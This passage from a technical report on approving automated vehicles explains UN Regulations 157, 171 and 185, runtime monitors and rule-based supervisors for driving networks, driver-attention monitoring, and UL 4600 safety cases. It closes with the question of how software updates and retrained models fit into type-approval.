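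The rules for driver assistance are looser. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a system "shall aim to detect" its limits, wording the regulation reserves for requirements that a system cannot always meet. If the system cannot detect a limit, the maker must document this and convince the authority that safety does not suffer. The supervising driver is supposed to handle any limits the system misses.

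After the monitor detects an exit, the vehicle still has to stop safely. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) sets out a safety argument for automated lorries running between depots. The monitor has to detect the exit, the detection has to start a stopping manoeuvre, and the manoeuvre has to end in a safe stop. If each step worked 98 per cent of the time, independently of the others, about 6 exits in 100 would go wrong. The paper suggests tracking the share of started manoeuvres that end in a safe stop. This measure is sensible, but it leaves out every exit that the monitor missed.

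### Handing over or stopping

Regulation 157 sets the timing of warnings and stops for cars with a driver who can take over. When the system reaches a limit or detects a failure, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take control, and escalates the warning within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a controlled stop no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. It is designed to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and switches on the hazard lights. After a severe failure, it may begin the stop immediately.

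At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². A map can give enough warning of a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, and the regulation requires the takeover demand to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A map can't warn of a sudden bank of fog, so although the car may slow down, the network can still have to drive for ten seconds in the conditions that prompted the demand.

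Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to resume control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to do so when nothing forced them to hurry. The automatic stop is therefore a routine part of the design, and its quality matters as much as the warning's.

Regulation 185 also covers vehicles that have no fallback user, a person who must take over on request. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the new rules distinguish features that rely on a fallback user from features that do not. A feature that relies on one has to check that this person is ready before it hands over control. If the person does not respond, the vehicle goes to a mitigated risk condition.

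The regulation specifies when the vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Under proposed guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the vehicle should come to a full stop with the parking brake on. It could stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. A car stopped in a motorway lane at night could therefore meet the condition just as one in a car park could, despite being in far more danger.

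The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explained this ambiguity by separating the safe state that a system can attain from the one people should expect of it. Suppose an automated car loses its rear cameras and can no longer change lanes safely. The best it can attain is a stop in its lane. But if a fully working system could have reached the shoulder with the same brakes, steering and surroundings, the expected state is a stop there. Judging the car by what it can attain rewards a maker for leaving out spare rear cameras.

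In April 2026 SAE proposed guidance that both kinds of feature must aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving their domain, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that China's mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, requires a Level 3 system to be able to change lanes during this stopping manoeuvre. ISO (2024) has standardised the manoeuvre in ISO 23793-1, which covers stops in the lane and on the shoulder. The standard does not cover how a system detects that it needs to stop, so a car could comply with it and still fail to begin the manoeuvre.

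### Inputs unlike the training data

A car can be inside its operating domain with every sensor working, and its network can still receive an image unlike anything in the training data. The network produces an output anyway, sometimes with a high confidence score. The cart in Eiheiji was on its approved path at an approved speed when it hit a riderless bicycle.

The monitor that needs the least computation treats a low confidence score from the network itself as a warning. An ensemble uses several networks, trained from different random starting points, and treats disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. Engineers can also train a separate network to compress and rebuild ordinary road images. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike those it was trained on.

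These methods have done well in simulation. In 2020 Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested the rebuilding method on a simulated car, and it predicted 77 per cent of failures, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead. Two years later a team including Stocco predicted 98 per cent, up to three seconds ahead, from maps of the image regions that most influenced the steering network. In 2024 Ruben Grewal, Paolo Tonella and Stocco reported that ensembles outperformed both methods and detected most failures without any false alarms. But the simulated cars had little to do except stay on the road, and the researchers caused many of the failures, for example by adding fog.

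Monitoring is harder on real photographs. *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, a 2021 benchmark by Robin Chan and colleagues, contains road scenes with objects the networks were not trained to recognise, such as animals and unusual vehicles. With each monitor set to catch 95 per cent of these objects' pixels, one that used the network's own confidence scores also flagged 72 per cent of ordinary pixels. The best method in the paper flagged 15 per cent, and by 2023 another team had reduced this to below 5 per cent. The test has only 100 images, and the researchers had used pictures of other unfamiliar objects to train the strongest methods.

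Five per cent of a two-megapixel image is 100,000 pixels, so later software has to decide which of them matter. A detector at this level can be useful for slowing the car a little, because a false alarm then does little harm. It is much weaker as evidence that the network will not make an unnoticed mistake. It also looks for unfamiliar objects, so it is poorly suited to catching errors on common objects that the network has learned badly. Waymo's cars, for example, failed to stop for school buses, a familiar sight on the road.

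Neither Regulation 157 nor Regulation 171 requires a monitor on the network, and Regulation 185 appears not to either. Regulation 171 requires a system to detect failures, including non-electrical ones such as a blocked or misaligned sensor, but a network that misclassifies a clear picture has not failed in this sense. Regulation 185 relies more on the maker's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests, as its Japanese co-chair told the World Forum according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A maker could therefore offer a network monitor as evidence or argue that the system is safe without one. The voluntary ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to recommending one, since its draft listed ways of dealing with unfamiliar inputs among the design options.

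### A simple rule that checks the path

A supervisor can also disregard how the network arrived at a path and check only whether the path is safe. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, published a set of rules for this in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The best known gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

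d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the automated car and v₂ that of the car ahead. The rule assumes that the car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the automated car keeps accelerating at a for a response time ρ and then brakes at only b. If the formula gives a negative number, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The automated car travels 12.75 metres during the response time and 67.6 metres while braking, and the car ahead needs 39.1 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore about 41 metres, or 1.7 seconds of travel. If a third car cuts in and leaves a gap of 30 metres, the supervisor overrides the network and brakes.

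Unlike a pedestrian detector, this supervisor has a complete specification. Engineers can trace it from requirement to code and test every branch, as ISO 26262 expects. Much of the difficulty is in choosing the constants. With b at 4 m/s² instead of 5, the minimum distance rises to 58 metres, and in busy traffic other drivers would keep moving into the gap. The voluntary standard IEEE 2846, from 2022, lists the assumptions such a model must make about other road users but leaves their values to whoever applies it.

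Regulation 157 contains similar arithmetic, including its cut-in formula and a minimum following time of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. These requirements apply to the behaviour of the whole car, so a single network could satisfy them without a supervisor. Regulation 171 goes further by requiring every car with a DCAS to have automatic emergency braking, which the DCAS may not switch off or suppress while it is active. In practice, this is the closest the UN rules come to requiring a supervisor.

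### When the supervisor shares the system's perception

The formula depends on the gap and the two speeds being right, and in many cars these come from the same cameras and network that feed the planner. If the car ahead in the example above is travelling at 15 m/s but the network reports 25 m/s, the true minimum distance is 66 metres. The supervisor calculates 41 metres and accepts the path because the actual gap is 45 metres.

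The problem is worse when the network fails to detect a person, such as a wheelchair user, because the person is then missing from the object list and the supervisor cannot calculate a distance to them. The supervisor can then approve a path through that person even though its code is correct and it passed all its tests. An end-to-end model may produce no object list, in which case a supervisor needs its own perception from the start.

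A supervisor's separate perception helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the main system's. For example, if the main system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a radar-based supervisor misses one in 100, and the misses are independent, both miss one pedestrian in a million. But if the radar misses half of the people the main system misses, perhaps because they are standing close to parked vans, both miss one in 20,000, so the supervisor only halves the risk.

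The Tempe crash offers some evidence for independence. The Uber car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber had arranged to be inactive while its software drove. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking switched on, varying the pedestrian's movements. The Safety Board reported that the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system, and the system was designed for pedestrians crossing the road, but the simulation still shows how much a second, simpler detector can add when it does not share the first one's mistakes.

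Regulation 171's clauses on emergency braking do not require separate cameras or a separately trained network. An authority that accepts a rule-based supervisor as evidence therefore has to find out where the supervisor gets its inputs. If they come from the network under assessment, the supervisor is good evidence that planning errors will be caught, but almost no evidence that perception errors will be.

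### Watching the driver

At Level 2 the last check on the system is a person. Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking, and the system may not activate unless this monitoring works. Above 10 km/h, the latest permitted responses to a driver who looks away are as follows:

| Time since the driver looked away | Response |
|---|---|
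| 5 seconds | A visual request to look at the road, normally with a sound or vibration |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, always with a sound or vibration |
| 13 seconds | An instruction to take over the steering immediately |
| 18 seconds | The car begins a controlled stop |

At 130 km/h the car covers 181 metres before the first warning and 650 metres before it begins to stop. The limits for taking hands off the wheel are longer. The first request comes after 5 seconds, or 10 if the driver is watching the road, and the stop may begin as late as 25 or 30 seconds after the hands left the wheel. If the car has to begin a stop more than once because the driver remains insufficiently engaged, the system must stay unavailable until the next engine start.

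The driver has to look back at the road for at least 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again. A driver who looked back for only that long every five seconds would be looking away 96 per cent of the time. The regulation requires makers to deal with repeated short glances away, for instance by requiring a longer look at the road, but does not say how much longer. Its introduction states that current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the road. ISO/TS 5283-1 (ISO, 2025) offers a framework for comparing monitoring methods but does not prescribe any.

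Level 3 monitoring has a different purpose, because the driver is allowed to do other things. Under Regulation 157, the car checks that the driver is in the seat, wearing a belt and available. It can infer availability from signs such as blinking or deliberate movement. A driver passes this check while reading but should fail it when asleep. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Regulation 185's provisions on fallback users include gaze towards the areas relevant to driving.

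Experiments suggest that warnings change what people do with their hands and eyes more reliably than they keep people attentive. IIHS, the insurers' research body, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which monitored them through the steering wheel. The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings and usually ended them within about three seconds. Escalated warnings became 64 per cent less frequent after the first week. The drivers learned when to respond but kept doing other things between warnings.

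About half of the warnings also came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so the sensor measured attention poorly in both directions. AAA, the American motoring association, found in 2022 that drivers were disengaged for about five times as long with systems that monitored the steering wheel as with systems that used a camera. Drivers also become less attentive as they get used to any of these systems. In an earlier IIHS study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drivers of a Volvo with steering and speed assistance were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the beginning.

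The studies are small, and most concern systems older than Regulation 171, which has stricter rules for camera-based monitoring than the Tesla drivers' systems followed. They give an authority good reason to require a camera, but much less reason to count the driver as an independent safeguard when it assesses the network, particularly if the network is good enough that a driver rarely has to intervene.

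### What the recorder keeps

When monitoring fails, investigators need to know which monitor failed. An ordinary crash recorder typically stores data only if the impact is severe enough to deploy the airbags, so it may record nothing when the vehicle hits a pedestrian. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, describe the recorder for automated driving, which logs a wider range of events and the time of each. It stores whether the system was driving, whether the system asked the user to take over, when it began an emergency manoeuvre or a fallback, and any severe failure. A collision or a fallback also triggers a more detailed recording of the surroundings and the vehicle's actions.

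Regulation 157 already requires such a recorder, and Regulation 185 will extend the requirement to other automated vehicles. Under proposed guidance, the data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a public standard, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The events that Chen and Hynd list do not include a warning that the network's input was unfamiliar, so the log may not show whether the car had a monitor for unfamiliar input or what it detected.

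GlobalAutoRegs reports that the final amendments to the global regulation set the recording period for camera images at seven seconds before and after the event. At 50 km/h, the seven seconds before the event cover the last 97 metres of the approach. If the network missed a pedestrian, these images may be the only record that the pedestrian was there, because the other entries would show normal driving, with no request to take over and no emergency braking before the impact.

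## Safety cases: UL 4600 and UN Regulation 185

An approval authority has to decide whether a car is safe enough before it goes on sale. By then the maker has test results, statistics about its training data, a boundary on where the car may drive and perhaps some runtime monitors. A safety case is a written explanation of why, taken together, these make the car safe enough to go on the market. Sidley calls it a structured, evidence-based argument.

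### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false, for example that the car stops for anyone crossing a lit street in front of it. Evidence is a record that another person can inspect, such as a log of test runs or the contents of a dataset. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, including its assumptions. Engineers usually start with one broad claim about the whole vehicle and divide it into narrower ones until each is narrow enough to test. Many draw the result as a tree, in a notation that Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s.

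Suppose a maker runs a dummy across a dark track ten times in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the car stops every time. The test report records the speeds, light level and distances, and a checklist has a tick beside "pedestrian braking tested at night". Neither document contains a reason to expect the car to stop for a man in a dark coat on a wet street. In a safety case, the maker has to give a reason, perhaps by using other data to show that rain and dark clothing barely change the detector's results, and a reviewer can then challenge it.

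The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) by HORIBA MIRA, a British engineering company, recommended that makers submit safety case reports to the regulator, because makers could then choose their own methods and the regulator would still have a record to scrutinise. Each report would describe the vehicles and their operation, the safety analysis, the testing and the maker's management system. It would also have to contain an argument that these items together are complete enough to support the claims.

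### UL 4600

UL, an American organisation best known for testing electrical goods, published UL 4600, the first standard for the safety cases of driverless vehicles, in April 2020. Philip Koopman led the drafting. A third edition in 2023 extended the standard to lorries. UL 4600 is voluntary. It is also goal-based, meaning that it specifies what a safety case must address and leaves the maker to decide how. The maker has to choose and defend its own maximum crash rate, minimum number of test miles and detection rate for pedestrians, because the standard sets none of these.

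Most of the standard consists of prompts, which are topics the maker has to consider. They come in four grades:

| Grade | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Mandatory | Address the topic in every safety case |
| Required | Address it unless it cannot apply to the vehicle |
| Highly recommended | Address it, or record a reason for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Nothing, though the topic may be useful |

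UL 4600 lets developers skip a required prompt that doesn't apply to their vehicle. The developer of a delivery robot with no seats can skip a prompt about passengers, for example, but a robotaxi developer must address it. The standard also lists pitfalls, which are weak arguments that engineers have made before.

The prompts on machine learning cover matters such as where the training data came from, how accurate the labels are, whether the test data are separate from the training data, and what changes when the maker retrains the network. In the British Standards Institution's stop-sign example, a maker working through these prompts would have to justify training a detector for British roads on German photographs, but the prompts do not determine whether the justification is good enough.

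UL 4600 requires an independent assessment. The assessor may work for the maker but must be independent of the people who built the system and wrote the safety case. The assessor confirms that the safety case meets the standard, which is weaker than confirming that the car is safe. A maker could conform by setting itself an undemanding target and arguing carefully that it has met it.

UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, each of which sets a threshold for a measurement and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, a maker might claim that its cars detect pedestrians late in no more than one in 10,000 encounters. If the fleet exceeds that rate, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the maker has to correct the car or the argument.

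Finding good indicators is a research problem. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two of them on recordings of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Both measures work fairly well for people, who often crash because they follow too closely. An automated car can keep its distance and still fail to detect a person, so late detections may be a better warning sign for it.

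### Adoption and scope of Regulation 185

The World Forum adopted Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 on 24 June 2026, about a decade after the UN began work on automated driving. Regulation 185 makes the safety case a legal requirement wherever governments apply it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, so the regulation enters into force on 30 January 2027 unless at least 13 of the 62 parties to the 1958 Agreement object.

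Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that it applies from SAE Level 3 upward, so the same text covers both a traffic-jam feature on a private car and a city robotaxi. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), called it "technology neutral and use-case agnostic".

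In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures, a non-profit concerned with AI's effects on animals, proposed counting animals among the "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs reports that some delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and that the experts postponed the question. An annex already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, so a manufacturer has to consider a deer on the road either way. The definition of "other road users" affects which of the claims about road users also apply to the deer.

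### The audited safety management system

Under the regulation, an authority first examines the company. The company's safety management system is the set of processes it uses to find hazards, decide what to do about them, control its suppliers and monitor its vehicles after sale. An auditor might ask who can stop a release, or trace one reported near-miss through the company's records to see whether anyone acted on it. *UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) notes that the system has to cover the whole life of the product.

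The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers selling in the United States, objected in its comments on the January draft that the requirements overlap with ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and other standards its members already follow. It also objected that the draft does not specify how often audits take place, what qualifications auditors need, or whether one country will accept another's audit. By comparison, UN Regulation 155 limits a carmaker's cybersecurity management certificate to three years.

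The Alliance objects more broadly that regulating processes does not set a minimum level of safety. This is correct, because a well-run company can build a car with a dangerous flaw. But some evidence about a learned component can only come from examining how people worked. A reviewer cannot tell from a finished dataset whether the labellers had clear instructions about people half hidden behind vans, or whether the team looked at the test results before choosing which network to release.

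### When a simulation counts as evidence

Manufacturers need simulation because road testing produces rare events too slowly, while a simulator can run a thousand variations of a crossing overnight. A simulated result is evidence about the real car only if the simulator reproduces everything the result depends on.

Regulation 185 therefore requires the maker to show that its test environments are credible. Earlier rules had similar requirements. UNECE's Regulation 171 has an annex of principles for driver assistance, and the European Commission included criteria in its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles. They cover five properties:

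| Property | What an assessor checks |
|---|---|
| Capability | What the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it |
| Accuracy | How closely its results match real measurements |
| Correctness | Whether the data and algorithms inside it are sound |
| Usability | Whether the people who use it have the training and procedures they need |
| Fitness for purpose | Whether it suits this system and its operational design domain |

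For a learned detector, the main question is how the simulator supplies the images. The simplest kind of simulator sends the planning software a ready-made list of objects, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. This can test whether the car brakes correctly, but the detector never runs. Replaying recorded camera footage runs the detector on real images, but the footage is fixed, so if the car brakes earlier than it did during recording, the images no longer match its position. A third kind generates images as the simulated car moves, which solves that problem, but the detector is then tested on artificial images.

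Suppose a maker simulates 100,000 night-time crossings with artificial images, and the detector finds the pedestrian in time in 97 per cent of them, with a statistical margin of about 0.1 percentage points. The maker then stages 200 real crossings on a track, and the detector succeeds in 88 per cent. The margin there is about 4.5 points, too small to explain the 9-point difference. The simulated pedestrians are probably easier to see than real ones, and another million runs would narrow the margin without correcting that error. The same simulator could still predict braking distances to within a few centimetres and be good evidence for a claim about the brakes.

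In June 2026, shortly before the vote, negotiators added a paragraph requiring makers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The requirement addresses the risk that a maker validates a simulator on braking and then uses it to support claims about perception.

The Alliance considers the credibility requirements far too prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individuals who work on the simulator. It argues that authorities should judge the simulator's outputs instead. That is the better test when the maker has real runs to compare them with. But makers use simulation mainly for situations too rare or dangerous to stage, where an assessor has little evidence besides how the simulator was built and by whom.

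### Track tests, road tests and the authority's own checks

On a track, the maker controls speed, light and the movement of a dummy, so the measurements can be used to check a simulator. Road tests include unplanned situations, but most of the miles are uneventful. The regulation requires makers to combine simulation, track tests and road tests because each method makes up for weaknesses in the others. It does not set the number of scenarios. The maker has to cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, which in the Alliance's view creates an effectively infinite test space.

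The safety case, which brings the evidence together, has three parts in the January draft: a description of the system, the safety concept, and the claims with their arguments and evidence. The June changes require the description to also cover how the system responds to failures, including any backup and any diversity between its subsystems. An independent reviewer examines the case before the authority does. The Alliance pointed out that the draft does not specify whether this reviewer must come from outside the company, what qualifications they need, or who is responsible if they approve a case that proves wrong.

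It also criticized the draft for mixing two tasks, showing that the car is free of unreasonable risk and showing that it complies with each paragraph. A car can meet one requirement without meeting the other. For example, it may comply with the paragraph on traffic rules by stopping completely at a junction where every local driver rolls through, and so cause rear-end collisions.

The authority or its assessor may also run confirmatory tests. Under the global regulation, each government chooses whether to do so. Passing them is weak statistical evidence of safety, since a car that passes ten runs could still fail up to 26 per cent of the time (at 95 per cent confidence). The tests are more useful for checking the maker's predictions. If the maker's simulator predicts that the car will stop 3 metres short of a dummy and it stops 1 metre short, the assessor has reason to doubt every other result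 from that simulator, even though the car passed.

Under mutual recognition, the other countries that apply Regulation 185 have to accept the granting authority's judgement of the safety case, and a manufacturer can choose which authority to apply to. Australia belongs to the 1958 Agreement but issues no type-approvals, so it relies on other authorities' judgement. According to Inside Global Tech, the global regulation instead leaves the review to an assessor that each country designates.

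Authorities will start applying the regulation before its guidance is finished. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the World Forum received a guidance and interpretation document in November 2026 and may vote on it in March 2027, about six weeks after the regulation takes effect. Britain has also found that some of the regulation's requirements have no assessment rule, and that some assessment rules correspond to no requirement. A working group on the regulation's practical use held its first meeting in October. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), described the regulations as a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

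### What the regulation says about AI

Regulation 185 sets requirements for how the vehicle drives, whatever technology does the driving. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) lists six groups of provisions in the draft global text: the driving task, interaction with users, safety management, test environments, the safety case and monitoring after sale. None is specifically about AI. According to GlobalAutoRegs, however, the draft included a statement on the use of AI, and in December 2025 the international associations of carmakers (OICA) and parts suppliers (CLEPA) submitted a paper to clarify it.

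A maker's duties concerning training data therefore follow mainly from its own claims. If the maker claims in its safety case that the car detects pedestrians, and a neural network does the detecting, the maker needs evidence about the network. This approach keeps the rules from going out of date when the technology changes, but one authority may ask for a full account of the training data while another accepts test-track results.

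The Netherlands proposed a remedy in October 2026 that would require makers to operate an audited AI management system covering data, model development, testing and changes, alongside the management systems they already need for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Like the existing audits, the new one would check how the company works and would not set a minimum performance for a neural network.

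### A claim tree for pedestrians at night

In an example with invented figures, a robotaxi drives at up to 50 km/h on lit city streets. One branch of its safety case covers pedestrians who cross in front of it at night. The top claim in that branch is that the car yields to them at least as well as a competent and careful driver would.

The maker first works out how far away the car must detect a pedestrian. If the car needs half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² on a wet road, it travels 6.9 metres before braking and 19.3 metres while braking, 26.2 metres in all. With some margin, the detector has to confirm a pedestrian at least 30 metres away. This turns a claim about yielding into one that engineers can test, and the maker divides the rest of the branch in the same way.

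| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The detector confirms pedestrians at 30 metres | 3,000 recorded night crossings, none missed | Whether the recordings represent the city's streets and people |
| 2. The planner yields to every confirmed pedestrian | Simulation with ready-made object lists, code tests | Whether real pedestrians move as the simulated ones do |
| 3. The car stops within 26.2 metres | Track tests on wet asphalt | Worn tyres, ice |
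| 4. A radar catches people the detector misses | Comparison of the two on recorded drives | Whether both miss the same people |
| 5. The car does not drive itself on unlit streets | Map of street lighting, light sensor tests | A lamp that failed this evening |
| 6. The maker will notice if claim 1 is false | Nightly comparison of detector and radar records | People whom neither detects |

Claims 1, 4 and 6 rely on evidence about the learned detector. If it misses no pedestrians in 3,000 crossings, the maker can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, assuming that the crossings are independent and typical. But if 1,000 robotaxis each meet ten crossing pedestrians a night, a miss rate of one in 1,000 would still mean about ten misses a night.

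Whether that is tolerable depends on the other claims. If the radar misses one person in 100, independently of the detector, both miss the same person about once in ten nights. If the radar misses half of the people the detector misses, this happens five times a night. A miss at 30 metres may not lead to a collision, because the detector may find the person a moment later. If it does so at 20 metres, a car braking at 8 m/s² on a dry road would still stop in time, but on the wet road it would hit the person at about 28 km/h. A reviewer who sees these numbers side by side in the safety case will ask for evidence that the radar's errors are independent of the detector's.

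The 3,000 crossings are also weak evidence about particular groups. If 30 of them involved wheelchair users and the detector found all 30, it could still miss nearly one in ten wheelchair users. Performance can also vary with lighting. In 2022 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that automatic braking for pedestrians was associated with 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting.

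The labels may also omit pedestrians. The maker counts the detector's misses by comparing its output with labels made by people who mark the pedestrians in each image. If a man in a black coat does not show up in a night image, the labeller cannot mark him, and the maker does not count the detector's failure to find him. The maker can reduce this problem by labelling from a different sensor, such as a thermal camera, and a good reviewer would refuse the evidence for claim 1 without a measure like this.

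The top claim also depends on what a competent and careful driver does at night. Such a driver may see a dark coat no sooner than the camera does, but slows down when visibility is poor. A maker that compares only detection distances could conclude that its car matches a human, even though the human would have slowed to 35 km/h. The tree needs a seventh claim, about choosing a speed, and checking the existing six would not have revealed the gap.

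### Objections and the record of older industries

Supporters of safety cases point out that no one can write a complete test for driving, so someone has to judge whether partial evidence is enough. They want that judgement written down, where a reviewer can find the weak step, rather than left implicit in test reports. A safety case also places the duty to justify the system on the company that knows it best and profits from it.

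A company that writes the safety case for its own car has an incentive to conclude that the car is safe. British industries have required safety cases for decades, and the Nimrod disaster shows how they can fail. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the aircraft, which should have identified the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. When BAE Systems handed over its work, 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading the reports properly.

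Nimrod weakens the usual reply that an independent reviewer will correct the maker's bias, because the reviewer there came from another company and still failed. The Alliance wants makers to be free to use internal reviewers, and there is a reasonable case for this, since they understand the system and have access to everything. Neither kind of reviewer is much use without the time to read the evidence and the power to stop a release, and these matter more than whether the reviewer works for the maker.

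Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the related objection in 2011 that people who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest. She argued that analysts should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. A maker can build this into a safety case by recording the objections to each claim and its answers to them, as in the third column of the table above. UL 4600's list of pitfalls and its performance indicators also prompt the maker to look for signs that a claim is wrong. Regulation 185 requires makers to report events after approval, which gives the authority some chance to find such signs itself.

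In 2006 William Greenwell and colleagues found faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. Reviewers also cannot rely on a formula to decide how much confidence an argument deserves. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA studied a dozen methods for calculating that confidence and showed that the methods could produce implausible results. An authority that receives a safety case claiming "99 per cent confidence" should ask where the number came from before giving it any weight.

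Evidence that safety cases reduce accidents is thin. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations from 1992, after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people. But the government accepted all 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry, and the industry changed a great deal at once, so nobody can say how much of any later improvement came from the safety cases. Leveson noted the lack of careful studies comparing safety cases with other kinds of regulation.

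Carmakers and their critics disagree about how confidential safety cases should be. The Alliance fears that reviewers will leak design details, or judge one company's car by what they learned from a competitor's. It also fears that lawyers in American civil cases will obtain internal safety analyses and use them as admissions. Fear of litigation could make safety cases less candid, because an engineer who expects to read the list of remaining doubts aloud in court has a reason to keep it short. If the law limited such use, regulators would get more honest documents, but injured people would lose evidence that might matter to their claims.

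Outsiders have to trust a safety case they cannot read. Waymo and Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, have published the structure of their safety cases, which is useful but includes little of the evidence. Secrecy can also affect the authority. In October 2026 Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether a supplier could get separate approval for a driving system that it sells to several carmakers. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every model, but they noted that the supplier might withhold information and that legal responsibility would be unclear. The Alliance itself suggests publishing redacted versions of makers' submissions where appropriate.

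Britain's nuclear regulators have used that approach. EDF and Areva published their safety submission for the EPR reactor, except for sensitive parts, and took comments from the public. The review is also evidence that outside experts can find a serious flaw in a maker's argument. In 2009 the British, French and Finnish regulators jointly objected that the reactor's everyday control system and its emergency shutdown system were too closely connected, so one fault might disable both. The companies changed the design, and in Britain they added a backup that does not use computers. A car has the same weakness if its supervisor relies on the same cameras as its planner.

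The regulators could find the flaw because they had the specialists and the time, with the British review running from 2007 to December 2012. The Alliance claims that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess automated driving safety cases at the depth the global regulation calls for. As an industry group that prefers self-certification, it has an interest in saying so, but Britain and Germany had made a similar point about AI at the World Forum a year earlier. Authorities can hire technical services and pool what they learn, and in September 2026 GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, set up a task force to exchange information about driving scenarios. GlobalAutoRegs records that NHTSA has begun work on voluntary guidance with proposed chapters on safety management and safety cases, and that comments are open until the end of July 2027.

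A lighter review is easier to defend for cars than for nuclear reactors, because a car crash kills far fewer people than a reactor accident might. But a reactor's design changes slowly after approval, so five years of review can support decades of operation. A carmaker may replace its network several times a year, and each replacement puts claim 1 in the pedestrian example back in question.

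## Frozen models and the approval of software updates

A type-approval covers a vehicle as the authority saw it, including its software. In the claim tree for pedestrians at night, the first claim rested on 3,000 recorded crossings without a miss, which tested one set of weights. If the maker retrains the network, nobody has yet measured how often the new weights miss people. The old result is still some evidence, because a network with the same design and mostly the same training data usually behaves much like its predecessor. But the two may differ in how often they make rare misses.

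Weights can change at three points in a product's life, and each gives an authority something different to test.

| | Who changes the weights | Versions on the road | What an authority can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training before release | The maker, in its data centre | One | The version that goes on sale |
| Fleet-wide retraining | The maker, which then sends the new network to every car | One, plus older ones in cars that have not updated yet | Each new version before release |
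| Learning inside a single vehicle | The car, from its own driving | Up to one per car | Only the starting point |

A car that learned from its own driving could adapt to a worn camera or to the junctions on its owner's commute. But 100,000 of these cars would soon run 100,000 different networks, and repeating the 3,000 crossings for each network would take 300 million crossings. Training on new examples can also overwrite what a network learned earlier, so a car that spent the winter on motorways might get worse at detecting pedestrians.

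### Freeze, then deploy

The UN working party GRVA has discussed AI since December 2020. Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021) proposed treating AI as ordinary software and a design choice, with no requirements for it in vehicle rules. Russia's expert also thought it impossible to verify how well AI systems perform. The parts suppliers' association, CLEPA, disputed this and pointed to black-box tests and statistical methods. But it considered continuous learning in individual cars an unsolved regulatory problem.

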